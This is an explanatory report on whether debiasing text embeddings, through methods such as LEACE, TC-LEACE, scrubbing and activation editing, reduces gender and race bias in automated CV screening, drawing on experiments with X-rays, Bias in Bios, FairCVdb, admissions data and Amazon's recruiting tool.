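Embeddings can leak gender within occupations even when gender and occupation are not associated. Suppose that half the men and half the women are engineers, and that one number in the embedding is 1 for female engineers and for men in other jobs, and 0 for everyone else. The number alone doesn't help predict gender, but combined with the person's occupation it reveals gender perfectly. A model that ranks applicants for a single vacancy is in this situation because the occupation is known. LEACE can also leave gender information behind in less extreme cases. With two groups it removes one direction, so if gender shows up differently in engineers' and nurses' CVs, at least one of the patterns will partly survive.

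There is some evidence that, before debiasing, text embeddings contain information about gender even among people in the same occupation. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) plotted BERT embeddings of biographies from which gendered words had been deleted. The painters still formed two groups by gender, and so did the accountants. A plot of two professions is weak evidence about how much gender information a probe could recover.

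### Tests on X-rays and photographs

He and colleagues tested their predictions on images. They measured leakage with AUROC, which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the attribute than to a randomly chosen image without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

They also calculated how well someone could guess the attribute from the label alone. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, this AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of each group that have the "yes" label. In the CV example, the difference is 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.6/2 = 0.80. Anyone who knows that a person is an engineer can therefore make a good guess about their gender without an embedding. This comparison matters for choosing a test, and the table applies their analysis to CVs.

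| Test of the debiased embedding | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the CVs used for fitting | Whether the method met its own constraint | Leakage on new CVs, nonlinear leakage, leakage within an occupation |
| Linear probe on new CVs | Leakage that this probe can find | Nonlinear leakage, leakage within an occupation |
| Strong probe on new CVs, all occupations pooled | How well gender can be inferred from the embedding alone | Whether the probe found gender itself or only occupation |
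| The same probe compared with a guess from occupation | Leakage beyond occupation, if the probe beats the guess | Leakage that exists although the probe loses |
| Strong probe within each occupation | Leakage among people in the same occupation | Leakage that only another kind of probe would find |

The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The label was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign that they had already been treated. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without, so the association was a little stronger than in the CV example.

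After LEACE, the X-ray embeddings passed the usual tests. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5, or chance, on the fitting data. On new X-rays, the best probe using the embedding alone scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. But a probe also given the diagnosis scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. It had scored 0.870 before erasure, so LEACE removed only about a quarter of the leakage above chance.

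LEACE also made collapsed lungs harder for a linear model to detect, reducing the model's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731. The loss was worst for patients with tubes. These patients correspond to the male engineers in the example, since both groups fit the general association and lose points when a method cancels it.

The second experiment covered 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA dataset. Across four image models, LEACE removed less than a tenth of the original leakage above chance, leaving an average AUROC within a label of between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, which LEACE isn't designed to prevent. For one model, a linear probe given the label scored 0.58 overall and 0.62 for the pairs with the strongest associations. The theorem explains only this smaller, linear part of the leakage.

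These numbers come from experiments on images, so they don't show how large the effect would be in hiring. Applying the theorem to CVs is an inference, but it is algebraically safe because the proof does not depend on whether the embedding came from a photograph or a CV. How large the gaps are in real CV embeddings, and whether they change many shortlists, remains to be measured.

### Erasing gender within each occupation

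TC-LEACE finds the direction in which gender varies among people with the label and the direction in which it varies among people without it, then removes both with a single map. As with LEACE, developers need the labels only to fit the map.

If averages were equal only within each occupation, the men in the CV example would still score 0.6 points more than the women overall, because more of them are engineers. TC-LEACE therefore looks worse than LEACE in a pooled test. On the X-rays, the probe that used the embedding alone scored 0.857 after TC-LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE, although leakage among patients with the same diagnosis was almost identical (0.767 and 0.771). TC-LEACE did keep the embedding more useful, as the linear model's AUROC for a collapsed lung recovered to 0.865.

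The results on face photographs were less convincing. TC-LEACE preserved more information than LEACE for strongly associated pairs, but across all 85 pairs the advantage failed the statistical test the researchers set in advance. They also found that neither method stops nonlinear probes from recovering the removed attribute. For an employer, TC-LEACE makes most sense where men and women are very unevenly distributed across occupations and a linear model produces the scores.

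Some debiasing methods can make the attribute they target easier to detect. He and colleagues tried a technique that other researchers had proposed for medical images, which subtracts the average difference between groups from each embedding. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear probe then detected chest tubes better than it had in the untreated embeddings, with AUROC higher by 0.07 to 0.14 depending on the image model. The subtracted difference was largely due to the diagnosis, so removing it made patients with tubes easier to distinguish from others with the same diagnosis. A vendor that subtracted the average difference between men's and women's CVs could make engineers' gender easier to detect in the same way.

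### New applicants and new tasks

In the experiments, the guarantees also held only approximately on data not used for fitting. On new face photographs, linear probes scored between 0.54 and 0.55 after LEACE instead of exactly 0.50. Nonlinear probes recovered much more from the same embeddings, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90.

Small groups are a bigger problem. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 examples. A linear probe could still detect tubes in new X-rays without a collapsed lung, with an AUROC of 0.65. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the same embeddings they were testing, linear leakage within each diagnosis fell to about chance, while LEACE still left some (0.56 and 0.53). More data would therefore fix the leakage with TC-LEACE but not with LEACE. In hiring, a developer would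 face the same shortage of data if they had only 100 CVs from female engineers.

Changing the task or format can weaken debiasing more than changing the sample. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) tested interventions that tried to neutralise the part of a language model's internal numbers that represented an applicant's race. An intervention developed on profiles written as prose did no better than a random one on the same profiles rewritten as bulleted lists. Most other attempts to transfer an intervention also failed, and the researchers concluded that the model represented race differently for different decisions. These interventions altered a model while it was making a decision, which isn't the same as debiasing a stored embedding. Still, CVs come in both prose and bullet points, and a developer who fits a method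 on one format has no good reason to assume that it works on the other.

### Attributes and combinations that nobody erased

A debiasing method can hide individual attributes and still leave information about their combinations. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) reports that an earlier adversarial method hid two attributes fairly well individually, but a probe could still recover a significant amount of information about the combined groups, such as older men. The paper's own method, FaRM, prevented this leakage in the same tests.

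Merging separate corrections can make bias worse. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) added or averaged the directions found for individual attributes, then removed the combined direction. Bias involving both gender and race was then worse than in the original word embeddings.

Correcting for one attribute can also harm people whom the correction ignores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of the gender pay gap, part of which is a penalty for motherhood. Adjusting for gender alone may disadvantage men who care for children. In a CV, the relevant sign might be a career break, which a gender label indicates only roughly.

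Testing every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021) shows that four attributes with two values each produce 16 combinations, or 81 groups if the tester includes broader ones such as older women of any race. A sample of 1,000 CVs would contain about 60 people per combination even if they were evenly spread, and fewer within a single occupation.

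## Does a debiased embedding lead to fairer screening decisions?

Debiasing can make screening decisions fairer, but in published tests it has removed anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the gap between groups. On real biographies from 28 professions, three linear methods reduced a 14-point gap between men and women by only about one point. On synthetic CVs with deliberately biased training scores, other methods removed most of a much larger gap. Scrubbing the text usually worked better on these CVs than adversarial training, and combining the two left a wider gap than scrubbing alone for four of nine embedding models. The most favourable result comes from editing a language model's internal numbers as it processed CVs, a technique closely related to debiasing an embedding. Bias scores calculated from the embedding alone are poor predictors of how much fairer the decisions become.

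### Embedding scores and application bias

The most common of these scores is the word embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It needs four lists of words: two sets of target words, such as career words (X) and family words (Y), and two sets of attribute words, such as male words (A) and female words (B). Each target word w gets an association

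s(w) = average cosine similarity of w to the words in A − average cosine similarity of w to the words in B

which is positive if the word lies closer to the male words. The WEAT effect size is

(average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose the associations are 0.3 and 0.1 for two career words and −0.1 and −0.3 for two family words. The averages are 0.2 and −0.2, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.22. The effect size is therefore 0.4/0.22, or about 1.8. If the family words also had associations of 0.3 and 0.1, the effect size would be zero, even though all four words would lie closer to the male words.

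Researchers first used WEAT to show that embeddings reproduce associations psychologists had measured in people, and later to judge whether debiasing had worked. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 recent conference papers that used WEAT or its version for sentences, but knew of no research confirming that a better score meant a fairer application.

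The researchers trained word embeddings, made them more or less biased, and measured both the WEAT score of each version and the behaviour of a system built on it. They repeated this across hundreds of models, two types of embedding, two languages and two tasks. The tasks were working out which person a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech. They measured application bias as the difference between groups in precision or recall. The recall difference corresponds to the qualified-applicant gap in hiring.

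WEAT scores and bias in the application were positively correlated in only a few conditions. For pronouns in English, the correlation was moderate with word2vec embeddings and not significant with fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation, because a moderate positive correlation in recall under one method of changing the embeddings was offset by a negative correlation under the other. In Spanish, there was no overall positive correlation for either gender bias or bias against migrants. The researchers excluded methods that delete a gender direction because they expected these to improve WEAT scores without changing the application. Their results therefore do not directly test projection methods such as LEACE.

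Modern screening systems use language models that developers first train on general text and often then fine-tune, or train further, for a particular task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing bias in the general model may not help after fine-tuning, and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully is more promising. But the general model still matters, since they also found that only changing how often certain things occur together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective with a pre-trained model.

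By contrast, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that training a model to be less biased on one task could reduce bias on a second task, after the researchers replaced the model's final layer and fine-tuned the model on the second task without further correction. The tests included predicting occupations from short biographies. However, the researchers had trained the model to behave more fairly on a real task, which is different from lowering an association score.

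Later research explains part of the disagreement about scores. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models and found that one variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in occupation prediction, while a popular test based on stereotyped sentences correlated less. Five models are too few to be confident in these correlations. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation that earlier research had found between embedding bias and application bias by measuring both on the same dataset. When the researchers measured embedding bias on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias.

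Matching the word lists to the application makes WEAT scores a better guide to bias in some tasks. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues using words taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even for pronouns, a WEAT score of zero went with a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) came to a similar conclusion. A low WEAT score from a vendor is therefore very weak evidence of fair screening, particularly if the word lists are unrelated to the vacancy.

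### Predicting occupations from biographies

Researchers can also use Bias in Bios, the dataset behind many of the leakage tests, to measure decisions. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built it by searching a large archive of web pages for lines in which a name was followed by "is a" and a job title. They collected 397,340 English biographies, ranging from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers. The median biography is 72 words and punctuation marks long. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which limited them to two genders.

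The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography with the first sentence removed. This resembles a recruiter's search for suitable people, but the labels are the occupations in the biographies, not hiring decisions. The qualified-applicant gap here is the difference between the share of men and the share of women in an occupation whom the system classifies correctly.

A simple model based on which words appear in the text recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those the model recognised. If a second system with the same error rates screened that smaller group, women's share would fall to about 9%. Across occupations, the model generally recognised a smaller share of whichever gender was in the minority.

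De-Arteaga and colleagues also swapped the pronouns and other explicit signs of gender and removed first names. This changed the predicted occupation for 12.2% of biographies when the model used averaged word embeddings, compared with 5.5% for the word-based model and 4.6% for a neural network. When they instead removed all these signs and retrained the models, the gender gaps shrank with little change in accuracy. But some large gaps remained, and for the averaged embeddings, the correlation between the gap and women's share of the occupation fell only from 0.86 to 0.71.

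Scrubbing can also fail if developers apply it inconsistently. The neural network trained on scrubbed text relied more on words such as "women" and "husband". When the researchers gave it biographies that still contained "she", it gave that word much more attention than a network trained on unscrubbed text did. The embeddings had linked "she" to other female words, although "she" was absent from the network's training text. An employer who trains a model on scrubbed CVs needs to scrub new applicants' CVs in the same way.

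Holstege and colleagues tested three linear debiasing methods on BERT embeddings for all 28 professions. They measured the gap with the original occupation classifier and again after retraining its last layer on the debiased embeddings. SAL, the oldest method, deletes the direction between the group averages but, unlike LEACE, is not designed to keep the rest of the embedding as close to the original as possible.

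| Method | Gap with original classifier | Gap after retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.20 points | 14.24 points | 81.55% |
| SAL | 13.26 | 12.90 | 81.47% |
| LEACE | 12.12 | 13.13 | 81.62% |
| SPLINCE | 12.36 | 13.27 | 81.64% |

After retraining, debiasing barely reduced accuracy, but more than 90% of the gap remained. Retraining also undid about half of the improvement from LEACE and SPLINCE. The results of the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. This is close to what the theorem about projections with the same kernel predicts, although the researchers used regularisation.

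The small effect is unsurprising, because making averages equal across all occupations does not remove the differences within each one. For example, a female surgeon's biography may differ from a male surgeon's in specialism or emphasis, which can affect whether a classifier labels her as a surgeon.

SPLINCE did have an advantage when gender and occupation were closely linked. Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers on datasets with progressively stronger links between being a professor and being male, then tested them on data without that link. The stronger the link, the more SPLINCE outperformed the other methods, both in overall accuracy and for the group with the worst results. When the link held for 90% of people, LEACE kept only 7% of the embedding's squared covariance with being a professor, while SPLINCE kept all of it by design. The advantage disappeared as the researchers weakened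 the regularisation. An employer recruiting in a heavily male or female occupation might therefore benefit from SPLINCE if it uses a regularised scoring model.

### Scoring synthetic CVs

Gaps are much larger when the training scores penalise women. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, using FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs, each combining a real biography from Bias in Bios with invented details such as education, experience and languages. Every CV has a fair score, calculated from the candidate's competencies and labour sector, and a biased score that disadvantages women. The researchers trained their models on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would have to, and kept the fair scores for testing.

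Across nine embedding models, from older word embeddings to two commercial models from OpenAI, a classifier given the biography's embedding and the other CV details identified gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy. After scrubbing, its accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's larger model leaked the most information about gender, so a more capable embedding isn't necessarily safer.

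For the screening test, the researchers took the 100 candidates with the highest fair scores and counted how many appeared in the model's top 100. They called the difference between men and women the recall gap, or qualified-applicant gap. They tried four approaches: using the original biographies, adversarial training, scrubbing, and scrubbing with adversarial training. Adversarial training changed the layers that process the finished embedding, so an employer could use it without access to the vendor's embedding model.

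The table gives the results for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and the average gap across all nine models. The numbers of people are calculated from the paper's percentages, which imply that the true top 100 contained 49 men and 51 women.

| Approach | Best men found, of 49 | Best women found, of 51 | Recall gap, RoBERTa | Women in the model's top 100 | Average gap, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
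| Original biographies | 44 | 18 | 0.545 | 23 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial training | 44 | 35 | 0.212 | 40 | 0.31 |
| Scrubbing | 39 | 34 | 0.129 | 42 | 0.16 |
| Both | 43 | 32 | 0.250 | 39 | 0.19 |

The untreated RoBERTa model missed 33 of the 51 best women. With adversarial training, it found 17 more of them without losing any of the best men. With scrubbing, it found almost as many women but five fewer men, so the gap between men and women narrowed partly because the model did worse for men. The researchers chose the settings of even the "untreated" models partly to make men's and women's scores more alike.

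RoBERTa's gap was nearly twice as wide with both methods as with scrubbing alone. The difference amounts to four more men and two fewer women, and the researchers reported a single test result for each set-up, so chance could explain much of it. Across the nine models, adding adversarial training to scrubbing narrowed the gap for five and widened it for four. In two of those four, the combined approach found slightly more of the best women, but the gap widened because the increase was larger for the best men. On average, the combined approach found 69% of the best women and 88% of the best men, compared with 66% and 82% for scrubbing alone, so an employer that looked only at the gap would reject a system that found more of the best candidates in both groups.

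None of the approaches reliably produced balanced shortlists. The test set contained equal numbers of men and women, so the ratio of women to men in the top 100 is also the impact ratio. After scrubbing, this ratio was 0.72 for RoBERTa, and only two of the nine models reached the four-fifths threshold. With adversarial training added, two models were again above the threshold, but not the same two.

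Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, obtained better results with the same dataset. They also trained on biased scores, but compared two ways of removing gender. In the first, they measured how much each word affected a model's score, listed the most influential words for men and women in each labour sector, masked these words and the names, and retrained the model. In the second, they used a form of adversarial training to reduce information about gender in a layer after the embedding. They then examined the top 500 candidates.

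| Training scores and method | BERT: impact ratio | BERT: best men / women found | RoBERTa: impact ratio | RoBERTa: best men / women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 0.95 | 77% / 80% | 0.92 | 74% / 77% |
| Biased scores, no treatment | 0.44 | 88% / 55% | 0.49 | 84% / 56% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 0.97 | 74% / 76% | 0.96 | 72% / 74% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 0.85 | 86% / 80% | 0.83 | 83% / 77% |

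Masking words almost eliminated the difference between men and women. It went further than ordinary scrubbing, because the influential words included "husband" and "children" and, in the education sector, "psychology" and "engineering". Some of these words describe relevant experience, which may be why the masked models found fewer of the best candidates than those trained adversarially. Adversarial training left a gap of about seven points, but it found at least as many of the best women as masking did, and many more of the best men. In a plot of BERT's representations after adversarial training, men and women were still separated within each labour sector.

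The length of the shortlist probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Suppose women's scores are on average 0.2 standard deviations below men's and both follow normal distributions. The impact ratio is then about 0.70 if 10% of applicants pass, but about 0.62 if only 2% do. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys kept 100 of 4,800 CVs, a much stricter cutoff than 500 from a pool of similar size. An employer therefore needs results for the cutoff it will use.

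### Editing a language model as it reads CVs

Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide the strongest favourable evidence in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. The versions of each CV differed only in names and pronouns, so any difference in the interview rate came from signs of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

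With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added information about the employer, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, the models, including commercial ones, favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

For four open models, the researchers then removed race and gender from the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally for each piece of text. They found the direction u that separated, for example, texts about Black and white people in a separate set of synthetic examples. They then replaced each activation v with

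v − (v·u − b)u

where u has length 1 and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. This is the same kind of projection as in early debiasing of word embeddings, except that it moves every text to the midpoint instead of to zero. The researchers applied it in every layer and to every piece of text. The table shows the resulting gaps in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, with Meta's description in the prompt.

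| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 points | −0.5 points | 0.4 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

Positive numbers favour Black or female candidates. After the edit, the race gaps almost disappeared, including the two that had exceeded 10 points. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. Mistral had favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges by 7.6 points over candidates from two mostly white ones, and after the edit it favoured those from the mostly white colleges by 1.0 point. This is impressive because the researchers had found the directions in synthetic texts that signalled race in other ways, and other researchers'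 attempts to neutralise race in language models had mostly failed to transfer to new formats and decisions.

Averaging across the four prompts hides some of the variation, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one prompt and men by 3.2 points with another. With the first prompt, the gap had been 3.6 points before the edit. Some variation is to be expected in samples as small as these, at about 110 CVs, but an employer would use a single prompt and so wouldn't get the average result.

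The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this increase, because acceptance also rose for Black candidates, the group the model had favoured. It accepted about 59% of them before the edit and about 67% of both groups afterwards. The study had no independent judgement of whether the extra candidates deserved an interview. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

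### When debiasing helps

Debiasing worked best in these experiments when signs of the protected attribute directly caused the unfair decisions. In FairCVdb, the biased scores penalised women for their gender, so a model that could no longer identify women had difficulty learning the penalty. Karvonen and Marks used CVs that differed only in names, pronouns or an alumni network. They also did not retrain the decision-making model after editing it, so it could not learn other signs of race or gender.

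Debiasing the embedding did little to narrow the gender gap in Bias in Bios, where the models learned people's stated occupations and the gap depended on more than explicit signs of gender. Hiding gender from such a model does not help it recognise a female surgeon's skills if her biography differs from those of most surgeons. Retraining also let the classifier use any differences that remained after debiasing.

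Combining scrubbing with adversarial training worked worst where scrubbing had already removed most of the gap. Adversarial training then had less gender information to remove, but it could still change the ranking in ways that helped men more than women. The results differed too much between embedding models to predict this from the method alone.

Real hiring data can contain both unfair penalties and differences in how men and women describe their work, so the benefit of debiasing could fall anywhere between these results. None of these experiments tested a debiased system against recruiters' judgements of real applicants. An employer can estimate this benefit by running its own past applications through the system with and without debiasing, at its usual cutoff, and counting the qualified people each version screens out.

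## What happens when the system learns from biased hiring decisions?

A scoring model trained on biased decisions reproduces the bias to the extent that it can tell the favoured group from the other. In a study of applications to a master's programme, adding 1 point to men's training scores and subtracting 1 point from women's would lead the model to rate an application 1.18 points higher if it appeared to come from a man. Debiasing the embedding can weaken this effect, but it doesn't supply fair scores for the model to learn from, and it can harm the better-qualified group when the embedding lacks information about qualifications. Models that scored applications against experts' criteria did best in the study. In hiring, much also depends on whether the model predicts recruiters' decisions or what happened to the people they selected.

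### How biased scores lead to biased predictions

The 1.18-point figure comes from Isley and colleagues' study of 1,112 master's applications. The study concerns admissions, but employers also train models on past human judgements of written applications. The researchers treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then made a biased copy by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same average from women's. Because they knew the size of the bias, they could measure how much of it the model learned, which nobody can do with ordinary hiring records.

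The model had no access to the applicant's recorded gender, only to the embedding and some structured data such as test scores. Suppose that an embedding implies a probability p that the applicant is a man. The average bias in the scores of applicants with that embedding is

p × b + (1 − p) × (−b) = b(2p − 1)

A model that accurately predicts the biased scores will include this amount in its predictions. To measure the effect, the researchers ran a counterfactual test. They used a language model to produce a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles, family roles and single-sex organisations such as fraternities. The male version's score minus the female version's is, on average,

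baseline + 2b × (p for the male version − p for the female version)

The baseline is the difference that would appear if the model had learned from the original scores. This is the 0.64-point preference for female versions described earlier, so it enters the formula as −0.64. Changing the apparent gender from female to male raised p by 0.91 on average. With b = 1, the formula gives

−0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.18

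The trained models broadly followed this formula. When the researchers admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, the proportion of women fell steeply as b increased, reaching almost zero at b = 2.5. The admitted applicants' average original score also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

The baseline and the added bias can also cancel out. At b = 0.35 the formula gives a difference of about zero, so the model would pass a counterfactual test even though its training scores favoured men by 0.7 points.

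A leakage test may not show how much bias a model will inherit. A probe predicted gender almost as well from a second embedding model (AUROC of 0.982) as from the first (0.996), but changing the apparent gender raised p by only 0.67 with the second model. With b = 1, the added bias would therefore contribute 1.34 points, compared with 1.82 for the first model.

Debiasing an embedding is meant to remove information about gender. After exact linear erasure, a linear scoring model cannot learn a bias that depends only on gender, because the embedding no longer correlates with gender. But recruiters' biases may not apply equally to all women. If a recruiter penalises mothers but not other women, a model trained on those decisions could learn to penalise career breaks, even if the embedding hid gender completely.

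### Bias when the past scores were fair

Isley and colleagues trace the baseline to missing information, for which gendered features can stand in even when the training scores are fair.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a post. Each applicant deserves a score of 10, plus 2 points if they have public service experience, which 60% of the women and 20% of the men do. The embedding reveals gender but not experience. The best available prediction is 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 11.2 for a woman and 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 10.4 for a man.

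| Applicant | Fair score | Prediction with gender visible | Prediction with gender hidden | Prediction with experience recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with experience | 12 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Woman without | 10 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10 |
| Man with experience | 12 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Man without | 10 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 10 |

With gender visible, rewriting a woman's application to appear male lowers her score by 0.8 points. Hiding gender removes that difference, but women then score on average 0.4 points less than they deserve, and men 0.4 points more. Recording the missing experience makes every prediction correct, so gender no longer improves the predictions.

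The admissions data are consistent with this explanation. After accounting for a detailed list of qualifications, Isley and colleagues found no significant difference between officers' scores for men and women. The estimated difference was 0.17 points in men's favour (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). The model's preference for female versions therefore probably came from gaps in the embedding rather than from the officers.

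### What went wrong with Amazon's tool?

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that Amazon's team in Edinburgh had built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using CVs submitted over ten years, mostly by men. The models penalised the word "women's", marked down graduates of two women's colleges and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure they would not discriminate in other ways. The company told Reuters its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

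Dastin attributes the penalty to the fact that most past applicants were men. That alone does not explain why a model that predicts who will be hired would penalise women. If Amazon had hired 5% of the men and 5% of the women who applied, and had judged both equally well, nothing in those decisions would have led such a model to penalise women, however few had applied. The penalty could have come from recruiters who favoured men, or from missing information about some qualification that was more common among the men.

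Some details in Dastin's account fit the missing-information explanation. The models gave little weight to common programming skills, and by the end they were recommending unqualified people almost at random. Models with so little information about ability would have relied on whatever else was associated with past success. But biased decisions could have produced the same pattern, and Dastin does not specify what outcome Amazon trained the models to predict.

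### The costs of hiding gender

The most complete remedy would be an embedding that is independent of gender, so that no model could learn anything about gender from it. Any decision based only on such an embedding must select men and women at equal rates. Isley and colleagues object that this can penalise a better-qualified group. For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 60 interviews, and 20 men and 40 women are qualified. A perfect screening system would pick those 60 people. Equal selection rates would require 30 men and 30 women, so at least ten unqualified men would take the places of ten qualified women. The researchers also warn that American law might treat this as illegal balancing by gender or race.

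Linear erasure does not achieve full independence, but it can still push decisions towards equal selection rates. Isley and colleagues tested making every number in the embedding uncorrelated with gender, the condition for linear guardedness. The resulting models still showed moderate bias in the counterfactual test, and the class they admitted had lower original scores than the class admitted by the models based on experts' criteria.

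The researchers also redacted the text thoroughly, replacing names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they", and neutralising other explicit signs of gender. A model could still predict gender from the embeddings of the redacted text, with an AUROC of 0.813.

A model that scores redacted applications always passes the counterfactual test, because redaction makes the male and female versions of an application identical. The model can still learn label bias from subtler differences. Suppose that after redaction the average p is 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. With b = 1, the model will give men an average of 2 × 1 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.6 extra points, even though changing the name has no effect. An employer that redacts CVs therefore learns little about label bias from swapping names and pronouns.

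A third method keeps gender in the text but scores both the male and female versions of each application and averages the two scores. This also passes the counterfactual test by design. In the public service example, everyone would score 10.8, the average of 11.2 and 10.4, so women would lose the points that had partly made up for their unrecorded experience. Something similar seems to have happened in the admissions data. The averaged models generally did better than the other methods of hiding gender, but they admitted substantially fewer women, and a less academically prepared class, than the models based on experts' criteria.

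### Evidence from real CVs

Parasurama and Sedoc doubted that general-purpose debiasing would correct for biased hiring data, and they also tested how well it hides gender in real CVs. They paired 174,000 men's CVs with 174,000 women's CVs with similar experience, education and skills, to avoid just detecting that men and women do different jobs. They scrubbed the CVs, averaged the embeddings of the remaining words, and trained a logistic regression to predict gender. Its AUROC was 0.68 with ordinary word embeddings and 0.67 with the debiased embeddings of Bolukbasi and colleagues. A language model given the same scrubbed text scored 0.82, so averaging the word embeddings hid far more information about gender than debiasing them did.

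Deleting more words hid gender better. The researchers could reduce the language model's AUROC for detecting gender to about 0.70 without making a separate screening model any worse at predicting callbacks. After they deleted 40,000 predictive features, gender was almost undetectable, but the screening model was useless. Even these results overstate how well the deletions hid gender, because the researchers did not retrain the gender classifier on the shortened CVs, and a new classifier might have found other clues.

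The words most predictive of gender included "technically" for men and "promptly" for women. Parasurama and Sedoc observe in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring* (2022) that many more things predict gender than people would recognise as masculine or feminine. A developer who removes only obviously gendered language will therefore miss much of what a model can use to predict gender.

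### Scoring applications against a rubric

Isley and colleagues prefer to address bias by choosing what goes into the model instead of trying to remove gender from an embedding. They worked with admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of a referee's endorsement. A language model scored every application on each measure, and these scores replaced the embedding.

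These numbers were much less predictive of gender, with an AUROC of 0.617. Models trained on them showed virtually no bias in the counterfactual test, however much bias the researchers had added to the scores. Using these models for admissions also produced the most gender-balanced classes and those with the highest original scores.

Adding the ordinary embedding back to the rubric made the model better at predicting the biased scores but worse at predicting the original ones. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains how extra information can do harm. If a feature raises the biased label but lowers the true outcome among people who are otherwise alike, or the reverse, the developer should leave it out. Membership of a men's sports club might be such a feature if recruiters liked it but members did slightly worse work than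 equally skilled non-members. An employer can seldom check this directly, because it does not know the true outcome, but it should not choose a model simply because that model best predicts past decisions. In this experiment, choosing on that basis would increasingly have favoured the ordinary embedding over the rubric as the bias grew.

The main findings held with other types of model, with a second embedding model, and when the researchers replaced officers' scores with students' first-year grades in core quantitative courses, which are less open to bias. Among domestic applicants, ordinary embeddings predicted whether someone was white with an AUROC of 0.919. Models trained on them reproduced an added bias in favour of white applicants, while the racial mix of the classes selected by the rubric models changed much less. The researchers could not run a counterfactual test for race because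 they had no versions of the applications with race altered.

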